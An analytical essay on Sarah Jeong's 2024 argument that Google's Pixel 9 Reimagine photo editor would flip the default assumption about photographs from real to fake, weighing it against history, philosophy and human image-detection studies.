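# Sarah Jeong's 2024 essay on the Pixel 9 photo editor and the end of trust in photographs

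## What Jeong argued, and the phone feature she argued from

Sarah Jeong published "No one's ready for this", an essay about trust in photographs, on 22 August 2024 in The Verge, an American technology news site. Jeong is a lawyer and journalist, according to PEN America's *Sarah Jeong*, and is a features editor at the site. Her essay appeared the week Google's Pixel 9 phones went on sale. The phones' photo editor let owners select part of a picture, type a description of something else, and get back a realistic picture with that thing in it. Jeong argued that convincing fakes had become trivial to make. Until then, most people had assumed that a photograph showed what happened unless they had some reason to doubt it. She predicted that, as a result of the change, they would soon assume it was fake unless someone showed otherwise. She called what people believe about a photograph before checking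 it the "default assumption".

### How Reimagine works

The Pixel 9's photo editor, Magic Editor, is part of Google Photos, Google's app for storing and viewing pictures. Its 2023 version could already erase an object or swap a grey sky for a sunset. According to WBUR's *Does a picture prove anything anymore?* (2025), Google announced in spring 2024 that it would open Magic Editor to all Google Photos users, whatever their phone. The function that worried Jeong, Reimagine, was new with the Pixel 9 and at first came only with it. Reimagine let users add almost anything they could describe to a photo, while the older tools mostly removed or rearranged what was already there.

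Isaac Reynolds (2024), who manages the Pixel camera at Google, announced the function in *9 things to know about Pixel 9 cameras* as a way to change grass, skies, trees and indoor decor. The newsletter Indicator reported in *Google reimagines deceptive photo editing* that Google also suggested bolder uses, such as adding a volcano to a picture of a child.

To use it, the user opens a photo, taps Edit, and marks an area by tapping an object, circling it or brushing over it. The user then chooses Reimagine and types what should be there. On its help page, *Edit your photos*, Google recommends using nouns and adjectives, such as "field of yellow flowers". The app offers several versions, and the user swipes through them, ticks one and saves it.

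After the user types a prompt, an image-generating model fills the marked area with new pixels. On the Pixel 9 this was a recent version of Imagen, Google's family of image generators, according to 9to5Google (2024). Reynolds explained the principle to WBUR using the simpler case of erasing something. If there is blue sky on both sides of the gap, the model fills it with blue sky. A brick wall is harder because the lines of grout have to meet on both sides, which takes a larger model that can use more of the surrounding picture. Google trained its models on millions of images, in which another brick generally appears between two bricks.

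Reimagine's new pixels have to fit the typed words as well as the surroundings. A bicycle added to a street should appear from the photographer's angle, lit from the same side as the parked cars and casting its shadow in the same direction. The model has no measurements of the street, so it relies on patterns in the photographs it learned from, which is why the match is usually good but occasionally a little wrong. Information Age (2024) reported that at launch Reimagine would not alter the people in a photo, though it would change the scene around them.

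### What The Verge's staff produced, and what Google said

Allison Johnson, who reviews phones for The Verge, spent a week testing Reimagine with several colleagues. They added car wrecks to streets, smoking bombs to public places, drug paraphernalia to a room, and sheets that seemed to cover bloody corpses. In an interview for Marketplace's *In the era of AI, photos aren’t what they used to be* (2024), Jeong also listed a helicopter crashed in a stream, potholes in a road, and an alligator in a deli. Google's safeguards blocked some requests, but the testers got past them.

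Johnson found that the lighting, shadows and perspective usually matched the original photo. She told WBUR that the results would look completely realistic to someone scrolling through social media. Jeong was a little more reserved. She thought that the alligator looked great but its shadow was perhaps slightly off, and that some of the pictures would not fool a careful viewer, though a lot of them would. These are the judgements of a few reviewers who set out to see how far the tool would go. They reported no failure rate and did not test the pictures on viewers who didn't know which were fake. Their successes are enough to show that an ordinary buyer could make a convincing fake, but not how likely any particular attempt would be to work.

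The editor's speed is less open to doubt. Jeong's opening lines, reproduced in NextDraft's *Picturing the Near Future*, describe images of an explosion in the side of a brick building, a crashed bicycle at an intersection and a cockroach in a box of takeout. Each image took her and her colleagues less than ten seconds to make.

Information Age carried a Google spokesperson's reply to The Verge. The spokesperson said the company had designed the tools "to respect the intent of user prompts", so they might create offensive content when a user asked for it. But the spokesperson said it was "not anything goes", and that Google had policies on what it allowed, had built guardrails against abuse, and would keep refining them.

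This answer is about offensive pictures, and it largely misses Jeong's complaint, which was about false ones. Google can write a filter that blocks pictures of corpses. But asking for a water stain on a ceiling is innocent, and the picture becomes a lie only when the tenant sends it to the landlord. When WBUR later asked Reynolds about the drug paraphernalia, he pointed out that people who inject prescribed medicine use the same equipment, and that everything depends on the context in which someone presents the picture. He said this in Google's defence, but it also means that no filter on subject matter, however strict, could have stopped the everyday fakes Jeong had in mind. Three months after the essay, she told Marketplace that Google had still not addressed her points directly.

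If a filter cannot catch such a picture, a label might at least warn the person who receives it. At launch, however, Google labelled these edits only in the metadata, with a note inside the image file recording that AI had edited the picture. The note used a standard format from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC). The photography site PetaPixel, in *Google's Lack of AI Transparency in the Pixel 9 Pro*, found no visible watermark and no mention of the edit in the phone's own "info" tab. Google had a sturdier mark, SynthID, an invisible pattern in the pixels that software can recognise. It put SynthID on pictures that its generators made from scratch, but only later on photos altered with Magic Editor. The altered photos arguably needed it more, because a viewer may know the real place they show and only one object in them has to be convincing, rather than the whole scene.

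Metadata is also easy to lose. Anyone can remove it with common software, and a screenshot doesn't preserve it. When Johnson posted one of the altered pictures to Instagram as a test, no AI label appeared. PetaPixel concluded that Google was not writing the kind of metadata that Instagram looks for. Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told WBUR that social media platforms strip metadata from pictures as people upload them, which could also explain the missing label.

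### The argument in order

Jeong conceded that people have faked photographs for as long as photographs have existed, but argued that faking them took skill and special tools, so fakes were exceptions and viewers could usually ignore the possibility. As examples of what this trust had made possible, she gave the pictures of Tiananmen Square, the Abu Ghraib prison and the Vietnamese "napalm girl", each of which came to stand for a whole war or uprising. In a passage that Pixel Envy's *Our Changing Assumptions About Photography* quotes, she wrote that people trusted photographs so much that anyone discussing the truth of images had to labour the point that some could be fake at all.

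People relied on the same trust in everyday disputes. A driver photographs the dent that was already in the rental car, a tenant the leaking ceiling, and a customer the cockroach in the takeaway. Each picture used to settle the matter easily, because the burden of proof fell on the company, landlord or restaurant, which would have had to explain why the picture was false and produce further evidence. This is what Jeong meant when she called the photograph a "shortcut to reality", in the closing passage that the weblog onfocus excerpted in *No one's ready for this* (2024).

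Jeong argues that Reimagine, the Pixel 9's photo editing tool, stops photos from serving as quick proof. Once any customer can add a cockroach to a photo of their takeout within ten seconds, the restaurant can dismiss every such photo as fake, including one from a customer who found a real cockroach. Her central claim is that "the default assumption about a photo is about to become that it's faked", which moves the burden of proof to the person presenting the photo.

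She expected this to do serious harm in three areas. In the courts, photographs would count for less as evidence. In journalism, reporters were already in what she called a "defensive crouch", checking the origin of every image that came in, but a passage quoted in Six Colors' *Google’s AI photo tools may be too easy and too good* (2024) shows that she thought the coming change went deeper than that routine suspicion. She dwelt most on the harm to videos of police violence. Bystanders with phones had recorded killings that the police then described differently, and large protest movements followed. She feared, as Song summarises it in *Don’t believe your eyes*, that such events might become nearly impossible to prove.

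Jeong also gave an example of someone already exploiting the new doubt about photographs. Earlier that August, Donald Trump, then the Republican candidate for president, had claimed that a real photograph of a large crowd at an event for his opponent, Kamala Harris, was AI-generated. Jeong thought he could try this only because people were now able to believe it. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. When people know that fakes are common, someone can avoid the consequences of a real recording by calling it fake. The example supports her argument well, but it is also a reason not to overstate the Pixel 9's role. Trump made his claim before the phone went on sale, and he could make it without using an editing tool because his audience had already heard of such tools.

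Speaking to Marketplace that November, Jeong gave an example of her prediction that people would come to doubt photographs by default. A tenant sends the landlord a picture of a leaking roof, and the landlord answers "fake news". She said the danger was that this answer would become reasonable. She also described a less reasonable kind of disbelief, in which someone sees a video of police violence, would rather not think about it, and so decides that AI must have made it. She warned listeners that calling a photo fake by reflex "is not helpful", even though photographs "simply are not what they used to be".

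### From easy fakes to a new default

Jeong's argument merges three claims that need different evidence. The first is that convincing fakes are now easy to make. The second is a forecast that people will come to assume by default that photos are fake. The third is that this change does harm even when the owner of a photo could prove it real.

The Verge's tests largely establish that fakes are easy to make, and nothing since has weakened that conclusion. Farid, who bought a Pixel 9 as soon as it came out, told WBUR that he was "blown away" and that Google had removed the skill barrier that used to keep most people from altering photographs. Later versions of Google Photos dropped the step of marking an area, and eligible Android users in the United States can now type or say what they want changed.

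It is much less clear that the flip follows. Jeong's landlord example is a convenient test because she said his disbelief would become *reasonable*, and there is a standard way to work out what is reasonable to believe given new evidence. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose the landlord is suspicious and, before he sees any photo, thinks that only one in five reported leaks is real (prior odds of 1 to 4). Of 500 reports, 100 are real and 400 are not. Suppose 90% of the tenants with a leak send a photo of it (90 genuine photos) and, while faking is hard, only 1% of the tenants without a leak send one (4 fakes). Of the 94 photos he receives, 90 are genuine, so when he gets one he should be about 96% sure that there is a leak.

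If 30% of the tenants without a leak now send a fake, he receives 90 genuine photos and 120 false ones. When he sees a photo, he should be only about 43% confident that it is genuine. He now has reason to presume that the photo is false, which is the reversal Jeong predicted.

The general rule is that the odds after seeing the photo equal the prior odds multiplied by a ratio: how likely a tenant with a leak is to send such a photo, divided by how likely a tenant without one is to do so. In the easygoing past this gives 1/4 × 0.90/0.01, or 22.5 to 1. In the bad future it gives 1/4 × 0.90/0.30, or 0.75 to 1. Other values fall in between:

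| Tenants without a leak who send a fake | Genuine photos | Fake photos | Chance that a photo shows a real leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 4 | 96% |
| 2% | 90 | 8 | 92% |
| 10% | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| 22.5% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 30% | 90 | 120 | 43% |

Reimagine does not by itself move the landlord down this table, because a tenant must be both able and willing to send a fake, and the phone changes only the ability. If 2% of tenants without a leak would lie to their landlord, giving all of them a Pixel 9 brings the share of fakers only to 2%, and the landlord should still be 92% sure. He reaches the bottom row only if almost a third of them are willing to lie. The Verge's tests contain no evidence about how many people would.

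Jeong could reply in several ways, and I think the calculation has to be adjusted for them. Some people who would never spend an evening faking a photo in Photoshop will be tempted when it takes ten seconds, so ability and willingness are not fully separate. The landlord also has to guess how many tenants lie. If news stories about the Pixel 9 persuade him that faking is common, he will stop trusting photos by default, even though his tenants are as honest as before.

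The sum also assumes one photo per tenant, which is reasonable for a landlord's inbox but not for a social media feed. Jeong told Marketplace that a Pixel owner could "spit out a lie" every six seconds, and that this changes how many false photos circulate. Starling Lab (2026), a research group at Stanford, similarly says that with current tools a thousand fakes are as easy to make as one. A handful of dishonest people can therefore post more photos on a public feed than a great many honest ones, so her forecast is stronger there than in the domestic disputes she used to illustrate it.

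The starting odds matter too. A landlord who thought real and false reports equally likely would still be 75% sure of a leak after seeing a photo, even if 30% of the leak-free tenants were faking. With the same share of fakes, his suspicious colleague would disbelieve the report. Fakes do the most harm to people whose word already counted for little, because they most needed the photograph. That fits Jeong's concern about police violence, where a bystander's video had to stand against an officer's account.

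Jeong's claim about harm holds even if it is still possible to prove a photo genuine. Farid told WBUR that his team had found an unintended trace that Google's editor leaves in altered pictures, which he was keeping secret so that Google would not remove it. An expert with such a method might show that a photo is genuine in an important case, but a tenant with a wet ceiling has no such expert. She can ask the landlord to come and look, or pay a plumber to write a report, but either takes more time or money than sending a picture did, and the leak continues while she waits.

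## Objections: photographs were always faked, and trust rests on the source

A common reply to warnings like Jeong's is that none of this is new, and there is strong historical evidence for it. Reynolds reminded WBUR's listeners that many versions of Dorothea Lange's *Migrant Mother*, a celebrated documentary photograph of the 1930s, lack a thumb that someone removed. Barrie (2025) recalls in *What the Photoshop Panic Should Have Taught Us About AI* that National Geographic used software in 1982 to move the pyramids of Giza closer together on its cover. During the 2004 presidential campaign, a composite of John Kerry and Jane Fonda on one stage fooled commentators.

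Predictions that trust in photographs would collapse are also old. The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, cites a 1985 cover of Whole Earth Review that announced "the end of photography as evidence of anything". People went on using photographs as evidence, which is some reason to discount Jeong's prediction.

### The same edit, by hand and by phone

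Jess Weatherbed, a news writer at The Verge, wrote *you're here because you said AI image editing was just like Photoshop* to end this argument. The article compares two ways of editing a photo to make someone appear to have a drug problem.

To add drug paraphernalia to a photo by hand, a forger needs a computer and editing software such as Photoshop, which cost $263.88 a year. The forger must find pictures of the objects shot from the right angle and in the right light, because a syringe photographed at eye level looks wrong on a floor seen from above. The forger then has to cut each object out of its background and blend it into the new one by matching colour and exposure, softening edges and adding shadows. With the Pixel 9's Reimagine tool, Jeong's colleague Chris Welch tapped an area of a photo of a rug and asked for a "medical syringe filled with red liquid", some lines of crumbled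 chalk, wine and rubber tubing. The software matched the angle and even the texture of the rug.

Weatherbed did not time the manual version or have anyone make it, and her point about cost is weak because, as she says, some desktop editors are free. Photoshop also has an AI generator, though she finds its results often less convincing than Google's. Her point about skill is much harder to dispute, especially because Google advertises it. In *Magic Editor*, a page in its online store, Google tells buyers that good pictures long required "mastery of complex editing software" but no longer do.

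Nick Heer, who writes the weblog Pixel Envy, says there is a key difference between what has always been possible and what is increasingly simple. He also describes how he once felt sure that someone had used software to make a widely shared picture of a rose growing through a crack in the pavement. The picture carried the watermark of a site famous for Photoshop contests, but he searched those contests and found nothing. It turned out to be an entry in a 2010 photography contest, and the photographer had probably just pushed a shop-bought rose into the ground. This is only one man's mistake, but Jeong expects everyone to start making it, and Heer made it about a picture older than any of these AI tools.

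Barrie suggests that the earlier panic faded because, as more people tried Photoshop, they found that faking a photo well was still hard and stopped expecting fakes everywhere. She offers this as one possible explanation, without data. If she is right, the calm after Photoshop depended on a difficulty that Reimagine removes, so the failure of the earlier forecasts is weak evidence about what will happen now.

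Another part of Photoshop's history fits Jeong's forecast less well. Weatherbed denies that society "ended up being fine", citing mainly the retouching of bodies. In 2003 the British edition of GQ slimmed Kate Winslet on its cover without her knowledge, and the editor said he had altered her no more than any other cover star. Weatherbed also cites a study in which media images worsened women's and girls' body image by the same amount whether or not a label disclosed the retouching. These people were harmed by responding to altered pictures as if they were real, even after years of public scandal about airbrushing. Widespread knowledge that an industry fakes its pictures evidently did not make people disbelieve them automatically. Jeong could answer that readers knew to expect retouching on magazine covers and in advertisements, whereas an edited phone photo can turn up anywhere.

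### Whose trust was it?

In *No One is ready for this*, an analysis of Jeong's essay, a student at the University of the Arts London made the more radical criticism that photographs were never a standard of objective truth. The photographer decides what to include and what to leave out, and the publisher decides what surrounds the picture. European powers used photography at home as propaganda for colonialism and racial hierarchy. Film itself was biased, because for decades manufacturers designed it to render white skin accurately. Habgood-Coote describes how printers checked their colours against reference cards showing pale women, known as "Shirleys" after the first model, while the film often left dark faces hidden in shadow.

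The student then turns to Jeong's strongest example, police violence, and argues that the idea of a recording disproving a police account is new mainly to privileged Americans. In the student's view, most working-class people and people of colour did not need photographs to know that the police lie, because they had learned it from neighbours, word of mouth and the history of their own communities.

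The argument about framing is true, but it concerns a different kind of error. A photographer who crops out half a crowd can mislead viewers about its size, but the people in the picture did stand there. Someone who uses Reimagine to add a bomb shows viewers an object that was never there. Learning to ask what was left out of a picture doesn't help viewers detect such additions.

The point about police violence does correct Jeong, who wrote of "our trust in photography" as if everyone had shared it equally. But it rests on a confusion between knowing something and being able to prove it to others. People who had seen an officer beat a neighbour needed a video to convince jurors, editors and voters elsewhere, who would otherwise have taken the officer's word. The philosopher Regina Rini likewise notes, in a footnote to *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), that phone videos of police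 brutality sometimes gave marginalised groups a way to confront a public that disbelieved them. The criticism therefore limits the default assumption at stake to people who used to believe photographs and had no other way to learn the facts, but it does not make the loss smaller for those who relied on persuading them.

The same disagreement came up again in 2026, when the artist Phillip Toledano suggested that society may be returning to an earlier state in which truth is local and each group decides what is true based on trust and proximity. A photojournalist replied in PetaPixel's *Photography's Truth Is Under Attack and Giving Up Is Not an Option* (2026) that this is a poor reading of history, and pointed out that people flocked to footage of the killings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti by federal agents. Everyone who was not on the street depended on those recordings because they had no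 local knowledge of what happened.

### Google's case for matching the memory

Google's product managers defend the editor by disputing what a photograph is for. Reynolds told WBUR that a photo is a story one person tells another by sharing it. He remembers the joy and family of a holiday morning, not the unemptied coffee mug on the windowsill, so a picture without the mug "better matches" his memory. A couple on honeymoon may have felt alone at a crowded viewpoint, and erasing the other tourists shows how it felt.

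His colleague Michael Specht made the argument more carefully in Domus' *What is a photograph in the age of AI, according to Google*. Specht separates two uses of AI. The first corrects the camera. A photo of a moving person in low light comes out noisy and blurred, which is not what the photographer saw, so removing the noise makes the picture more faithful. The second lets people show how they experienced a scene, for instance by deleting strangers, or make a creative choice such as replacing the sky. He said his mother would need a long tutorial to use Photoshop, and that Google wants to give everyone what professionals already had.

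Specht's first use is a good argument, because an unedited file is not reality either. But it works only because edits can be judged against the actual scene rather than the photographer's wishes, and that standard counts against an edit that adds a wrecked car. Allison Johnson, The Verge's phone reviewer, objected even to innocent deletions, on more modest grounds. She told WBUR that if you remove every other tourist from a picture of a waterfall in Iceland, "it just looks like the rapture happened", and the photo can no longer take you back to the day. Reynolds answered that he goes to such places at sunrise so that he can photograph them empty. Hany Farid, the forensics specialist, thought this undercut the defence, because Reynolds would have no reason to get up early if only the memory mattered.

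Farid's main reply was that holiday pictures are only a small part of photography. Courts use photographs when someone's liberty is at stake, and prosecutors in The Hague use them to pursue war crimes. He did not object to people editing pictures for their families. But when he was interviewed, during the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, fake pictures of the Hollywood sign in flames were circulating. A person who posts such a picture is making a claim about the city, whatever it means to them privately, and Farid feared that these pictures would distract emergency services.

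Reynolds's second defence was that people should be sceptical of images and "always should have been". Even with a picture at the top of a New York Times article, he said, readers should ask what story its editors want to tell and how many other frames they rejected. He thought it mattered most that a picture keeps its context, and he wanted captions and AI labels to reach the final viewer. This is sensible advice about selection, but the programme's host, Meghna Chakrabarti, objected that she was asking about facts, not interpretation. If everyone followed his advice "regardless of who's publishing the image", as he put it, they would come close to adopting the default that Jeong warned of.

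Farid rejected the comparison outright. He does not start from suspicion when he reads the New York Times, because the people who run it know something about the pictures they publish and work under professional standards, but he does when a picture reaches him online from an unknown source. In the landlord calculation, the source sets the starting odds. Judging pictures by their source is better than doubting them all equally, though it puts a stranger who takes a picture with a phone at a disadvantage.

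### Does the edited picture change the memory?

Google's defence also assumes that the owner's memory stays the same while they edit the picture to match it. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2024), an experiment led from the MIT Media Lab, tested whether an edited picture can also change the memory. The team included Elizabeth Loftus, the psychologist whose work established that suggestion can create false memories.

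The researchers recruited 200 people in the United States and showed them the same 24 photographs for two minutes, including daily scenes, politicians and documentary pictures. The participants played Pac-Man for two minutes, and then each of four groups of 50 saw a second version of the set: the originals again, AI-edited images, five-second AI videos made from the originals, or AI videos made from the edited images. For the edited sets, the researchers had altered 12 of the 24 pictures with Photoshop's AI tools, for example by adding a military vehicle to one and removing melted ice from another. Afterwards, everyone answered one question about each original photograph, with the crucial detail masked, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Participants could answer "unsure", and the researchers counted a wrong answer as a false memory.

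| What the group saw the second time | False memories | Average number out of 12 | Relative to the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images (control) | 18.9% | 2.3 | 1 |
| AI videos of the originals | 23.7% | 2.8 | 1.25 times |
| AI-edited images | 31.4% | 3.8 | 1.67 times |
| AI videos of the edited images | 38.7% | 4.6 | 2.05 times |

The groups did not differ on the 12 unedited pictures, which suggests that the edits caused the gap. People who saw videos of edited images were also more confident in their false memories, at 5.4 against 4.5 in the control group. Participants who scored higher on distrust of the media and institutions did not do significantly better.

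These pictures were labeled as enhanced, and the instructions told participants to expect "filtered" versions. A general warning therefore did not prevent the effect. But all four groups saw the label, so the experiment cannot show whether it reduced the effect.

The study differs from Reynolds's windowsill case. Participants were remembering strangers' pictures that they had seen for about five seconds each, not mornings they had lived through, and they were tested only minutes later. Some may have mixed up two similar images. Someone else had also made the edits. Pataranutaporn and colleagues expect that people might eventually forget their own edits and be misled in the same way, but they leave that for future research. The result still weakens the idea that memory is a fixed standard for a photo to match. Chakrabarti gave an everyday example of what an edit can lose. The mug might have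 belonged to an uncle who died a month later, and nobody could have known that when they erased it.

### A backstop, or a practice

Philosophers were already debating these questions before the Pixel 9, mostly in connection with deepfakes, which are recordings fabricated or altered with machine learning. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Don Fallis of Northeastern University argued that people believe recordings partly because faking them is expensive. Once faking is cheap, he argued, a video or photograph carries less information and could end up "no more probative" than a drawing.

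Most of what people know comes from what others tell them. Recordings act as what Rini calls an epistemic backstop for this testimony. They correct particular lies, as when the White House tapes exposed Richard Nixon's part in the Watergate cover-up. They also discourage lies, because a witness to a public event knows that someone may have filmed it. Rini thinks this second effect matters more.

In her view, a recording can do this only because it does not depend on anyone's word. She compares an oil painting of Queen Victoria's dog Looty with a photograph of the same animal. The painting is only as reliable as the painter's skill and honesty, while the photograph gives something closer to seeing the dog. If people learn that recordings can be fabricated at will, they will treat them as they treat paintings, as someone's word. She imagines a series of public disputes in which a politician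 denies a recording and nobody can settle the matter. The gravest danger, she argues, is that people will come to distrust all recordings by reflex, not that they will believe fakes. Jeong made nearly the same forecast four years later.

Rini and Jeong differ over still photographs. Rini thinks that Photoshop may already have reduced them to testimony, and that people kept using them because video served as a backstop. For example, when an odd picture of Joe Biden apparently nibbling his wife's finger circulated in 2019, a journalist looked for the video. If Rini is right, Jeong dates the change too late for photographs, and the more serious loss comes when video becomes unreliable too. The MIT-led team had already used a commercial tool in 2024 to turn its edited stills into realistic video. Rini also limits the backstop mainly to public events. It doesn't cover Jeong's examples of the rental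 car and the leaking ceiling, since usually nobody else was filming.

Habgood-Coote rejects this picture because he thinks recordings never were independent of other people. Someone who reads a thermometer isn't trusting a particular person, but does rely on many people to have designed, made and maintained it properly. Recordings, he argues, are likewise trustworthy when the people who make and distribute them follow good norms and punish those who don't. Deceptive fakes break those norms and so make recordings less reliable to some degree, but on his view they do not turn a kind of perception into a kind of hearsay.

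Habgood-Coote draws his evidence from history. In 1869, after a trial over William Mumler's double-exposed "spirit photographs", a New York newspaper asked who could trust the accuracy of a photograph from then on. Two years later Eugène Appert sold staged montages of atrocities by the Paris Commune as if they were real. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody 'fakes'", and newspapers of the time routinely retouched their pictures by hand. Following the historian Andie Tucher, Habgood-Coote credits the change to news photographers, who built a professional identity around reporting facts and turned "faker" into an insult. He argues that if widespread manipulation made recordings useless as a source of knowledge, they would have been useless for much of their history. In his view, people who talk of an apocalypse are looking for a technical cure when the problem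 lies in how people produce and share pictures.

The idea that trust rests on the source explains well why Farid trusts a newspaper, and it is the best reason to doubt that a phone feature could end trust in all photographs at once. It works less well for the pictures Jeong cared about. A newspaper can fire a photographer who fakes pictures, but tenants and bystanders face no such professional penalty. People trusted their pictures mostly because few of them could have made a good fake. Ordinary honesty still restrains them, but less than the risk of losing a career restrains a professional.

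Part of Habgood-Coote's case is also out of date. Writing in early 2023, he pointed to blurry, badly aligned videos of Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin as a sign of how much skill a convincing deepfake took. Using Reimagine takes almost no skill. The professional norms he admires also took decades to form, which gives some support to Rini's warning that the transition can be painful even when a change ends well.

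### What the worried would do

Robin Rendle is the harshest of the writers who share Jeong's alarm. In a passage quoted on Ben Werdmuller's blog, Rendle calls the feature "immoral because confusion and deception is the point of this product", and sees only shady uses for it. That goes too far, since someone who replaces a grey sky in a picture for their own wall deceives nobody. A weaker version of the argument is more persuasive: unlike liars, people who want a fantasy picture rarely need it to pass as a real one.

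Six Colors, a weblog about Apple, held the companies responsible. It urged Apple to stay out of generative image tools and praised Procreate, which makes a drawing app, for refusing to follow other companies. It rejected the excuse that someone else would build the tools anyway. Samsung's phones already offered similar editing, so a refusal by Google alone would not have kept it off people's phones. But Jeong's complaint was about how many people had easy access to the tool, and that depends on what the largest companies install.

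Werdmuller takes Rendle to imply that the feature should probably be illegal, but he thinks a ban is impractical because the technology is already out. Instead, he thinks publishers should earn a community's trust and readers should find outlets that deserve it. He sees some promise in signed records of a picture's origin, which newsrooms such as the Associated Press support. However, he expects forgers to work around them.

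However, a source can abuse that trust. Fstoppers' *Photojournalism Can't Fight AI Disinformation Alone* recounts that in 2026 the White House posted an altered photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had protested at a church in St. Paul. The deception was easy to expose because Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, had posted the original. Without the original, viewers who judged the picture by its source would have had little reason to question it. Werdmuller concedes that trusted sources do not help in legal disputes, where the person holding the photograph is often one of the parties.

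## Whether people have stopped believing real photographs

A viewer can misjudge a photograph by believing a fake or by rejecting a real one. Anyone who believed the White House's altered photograph made the first mistake, but Jeong predicted that the second would become normal. Evidence that people believe fakes can even count against her prediction, because people who assumed every picture was fake would be hard to fool.

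In December 2025, someone posted an AI-made picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster after a minor earthquake in England. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* that Network Rail halted trains until it had completed safety inspections, which delayed 32 services. Its managers may well have doubted the picture, since a railway has to act on even a small chance that a bridge is failing, but they plainly did not start by assuming it was fake.

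### How often people call real pictures fake

The largest set of judgements from around the time of the essay comes from Real or Not, an online game run by Microsoft. Players saw 15 pictures, one at a time, and said whether each was real or AI-made. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) covers about 287,000 judgements that 12,500 players made between 1 and 8 August 2024, two weeks before Jeong published her essay. The players were right 62% of the time, and the published totals imply that they called about 40% of the real pictures AI-made.

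Later experiments used other pictures and other people:

- Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people between August 2025 and January 2026. Each judged ten real faces and ten AI-made ones. According to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), participants got 85.7% of the real faces right.
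- Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 short, silent video clips, half of them real.
- Kamali and her team tested 32 intelligence analysts working for the US government in 2024.
- Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, studied a Reddit forum, r/RealOrAI, where members post pictures and videos and debate whether they are real. He compared the forum's collective verdict with the true answer for 285 posts whose submitters knew it.

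The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published figures, compare how many items people called AI-made with how many really were.

| Study | Correct overall | Real items called AI | All items called AI | Items that were AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roca and colleagues, online players | 62% | about 40% | about 55% | 68% |
| Kamali and colleagues, analysts before training | 72% | 33% | 56% | 51% |
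| Kim and Kim, portraits | 85% | 14% | 50% | 50% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, video clips | 60% | 36% | 47% | 50% |
| Elmas, Reddit forum | 72% | 33% | 53% | 42% |

If people now disbelieved photographs by default, they would call most real pictures fake, but they did not do so in any of these tests. They still rejected many. The lowest rejection rate, 14%, came from an easy task and a young sample. Almost four in five participants were under 40, and accuracy fell from 88.5% among people in their twenties to 71.8% among people in their fifties.

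The tests also encourage doubt by asking "real or AI?", a question nobody asks a person scrolling through a feed. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) draws on truth-default theory, which holds that people accept what they are told unless something makes them suspicious. The experiments therefore measure how people judge a picture once the question has made them suspicious, and only indirectly what they assume beforehand.

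Comparing the last two columns helps to separate poor detection from suspicion. Microsoft's players called fewer pictures AI-made than actually were, so they rejected real photographs mostly because they could not tell the difference. Sarfraz and colleagues' viewers called slightly less than half of the clips AI-made when exactly half were, which doesn't support the paper's claim of a general bias towards assuming that clips were synthetic. Nature footage was an exception, since viewers took about 52% of the real environmental clips for AI, the closest these results come to a flip from trust to suspicion. The analysts and the Reddit forum leaned towards suspicion, perhaps because they look for fakes as a job or a hobby.

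When people are bad at detecting fakes, what they believe about a picture depends largely on what they assumed before looking. Suppose a viewer thinks a picture is equally likely to be real or fake, then studies it and decides that it looks fake. If she is as accurate as Microsoft's players, who called 63% of AI pictures and 40% of real ones fake, the chance that it is fake rises only from 50% to about 61%.

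How a real photograph looks also affects whether people doubt it. The three pictures that Microsoft's players misjudged most often were all real and came from the US national archives. Players were right only 12.6% of the time about the worst of them, a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan with odd light and helicopter blades frozen by a fast shutter. In a separate experiment, which according to Kellogg Insight involved more than 50,000 people, participants correctly identified real photographs 74% of the time on average. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports that accuracy on individual real photographs ranged from 28% to 92%.

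Roca and colleagues suspect that people associate AI with a polished, studio-like style, and they found that the AI pictures that fooled players most looked realistic but unprofessional. If so, photojournalists with good cameras are more likely to be wrongly suspected than Jeong's tenant with a phone. The tenant's landlord, however, may be fooled by an edited photo. Players spotted fewer than half of the pictures in which AI had replaced a single object in a real photograph, which is the kind of edit Reimagine makes. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) deliberately used difficult pictures, and its 165 users were right only 54% of the time. These results show that people are easy to fool, which supports Jeong's claim about the tool but not her forecast that the public will stop trusting photographs.

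### Whether suspicion is growing

None of those averages shows a trend, because each team used different pictures. Elmas followed one group over time. On the forum he studied, a submitter who knows whether a post is real or AI-made can challenge other users to guess. After 12 hours, a bot summarises the comments and then reveals the answer, so earlier commenters haven't seen it. Users collectively misjudged 55 of 166 real posts as AI-made and missed 24 of 119 AI-made ones.

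Between May 2025 and April 2026, the odds that forum members would call a real post AI-made grew by about 16% a month. The odds that they would correctly identify an AI-made post grew at a similar rate, so overall accuracy barely changed. Members had apparently become more inclined to call any post AI-made, without getting better at telling the difference.

This is the clearest measured shift in the direction Jeong predicted. In the most suspicious months, members' average estimate of the chance that a real post was AI-made reached 46–51%, close to the point where they would presume real posts were fake. But people who join a forum for spotting AI are unusual, and some of the rise may come from trickier posts, since submitters who want to stump the others have a reason to choose real pictures that look fake. The rise is still good evidence that people who think about AI images a lot have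 lost some trust in photographs.

Elmas also found that members seldom checked where a picture came from. Only 4% of the reasons they gave concerned its source, while about 70% concerned visible details such as lighting or anatomy. They mostly judged pictures by eye, which the experiments suggest works badly.

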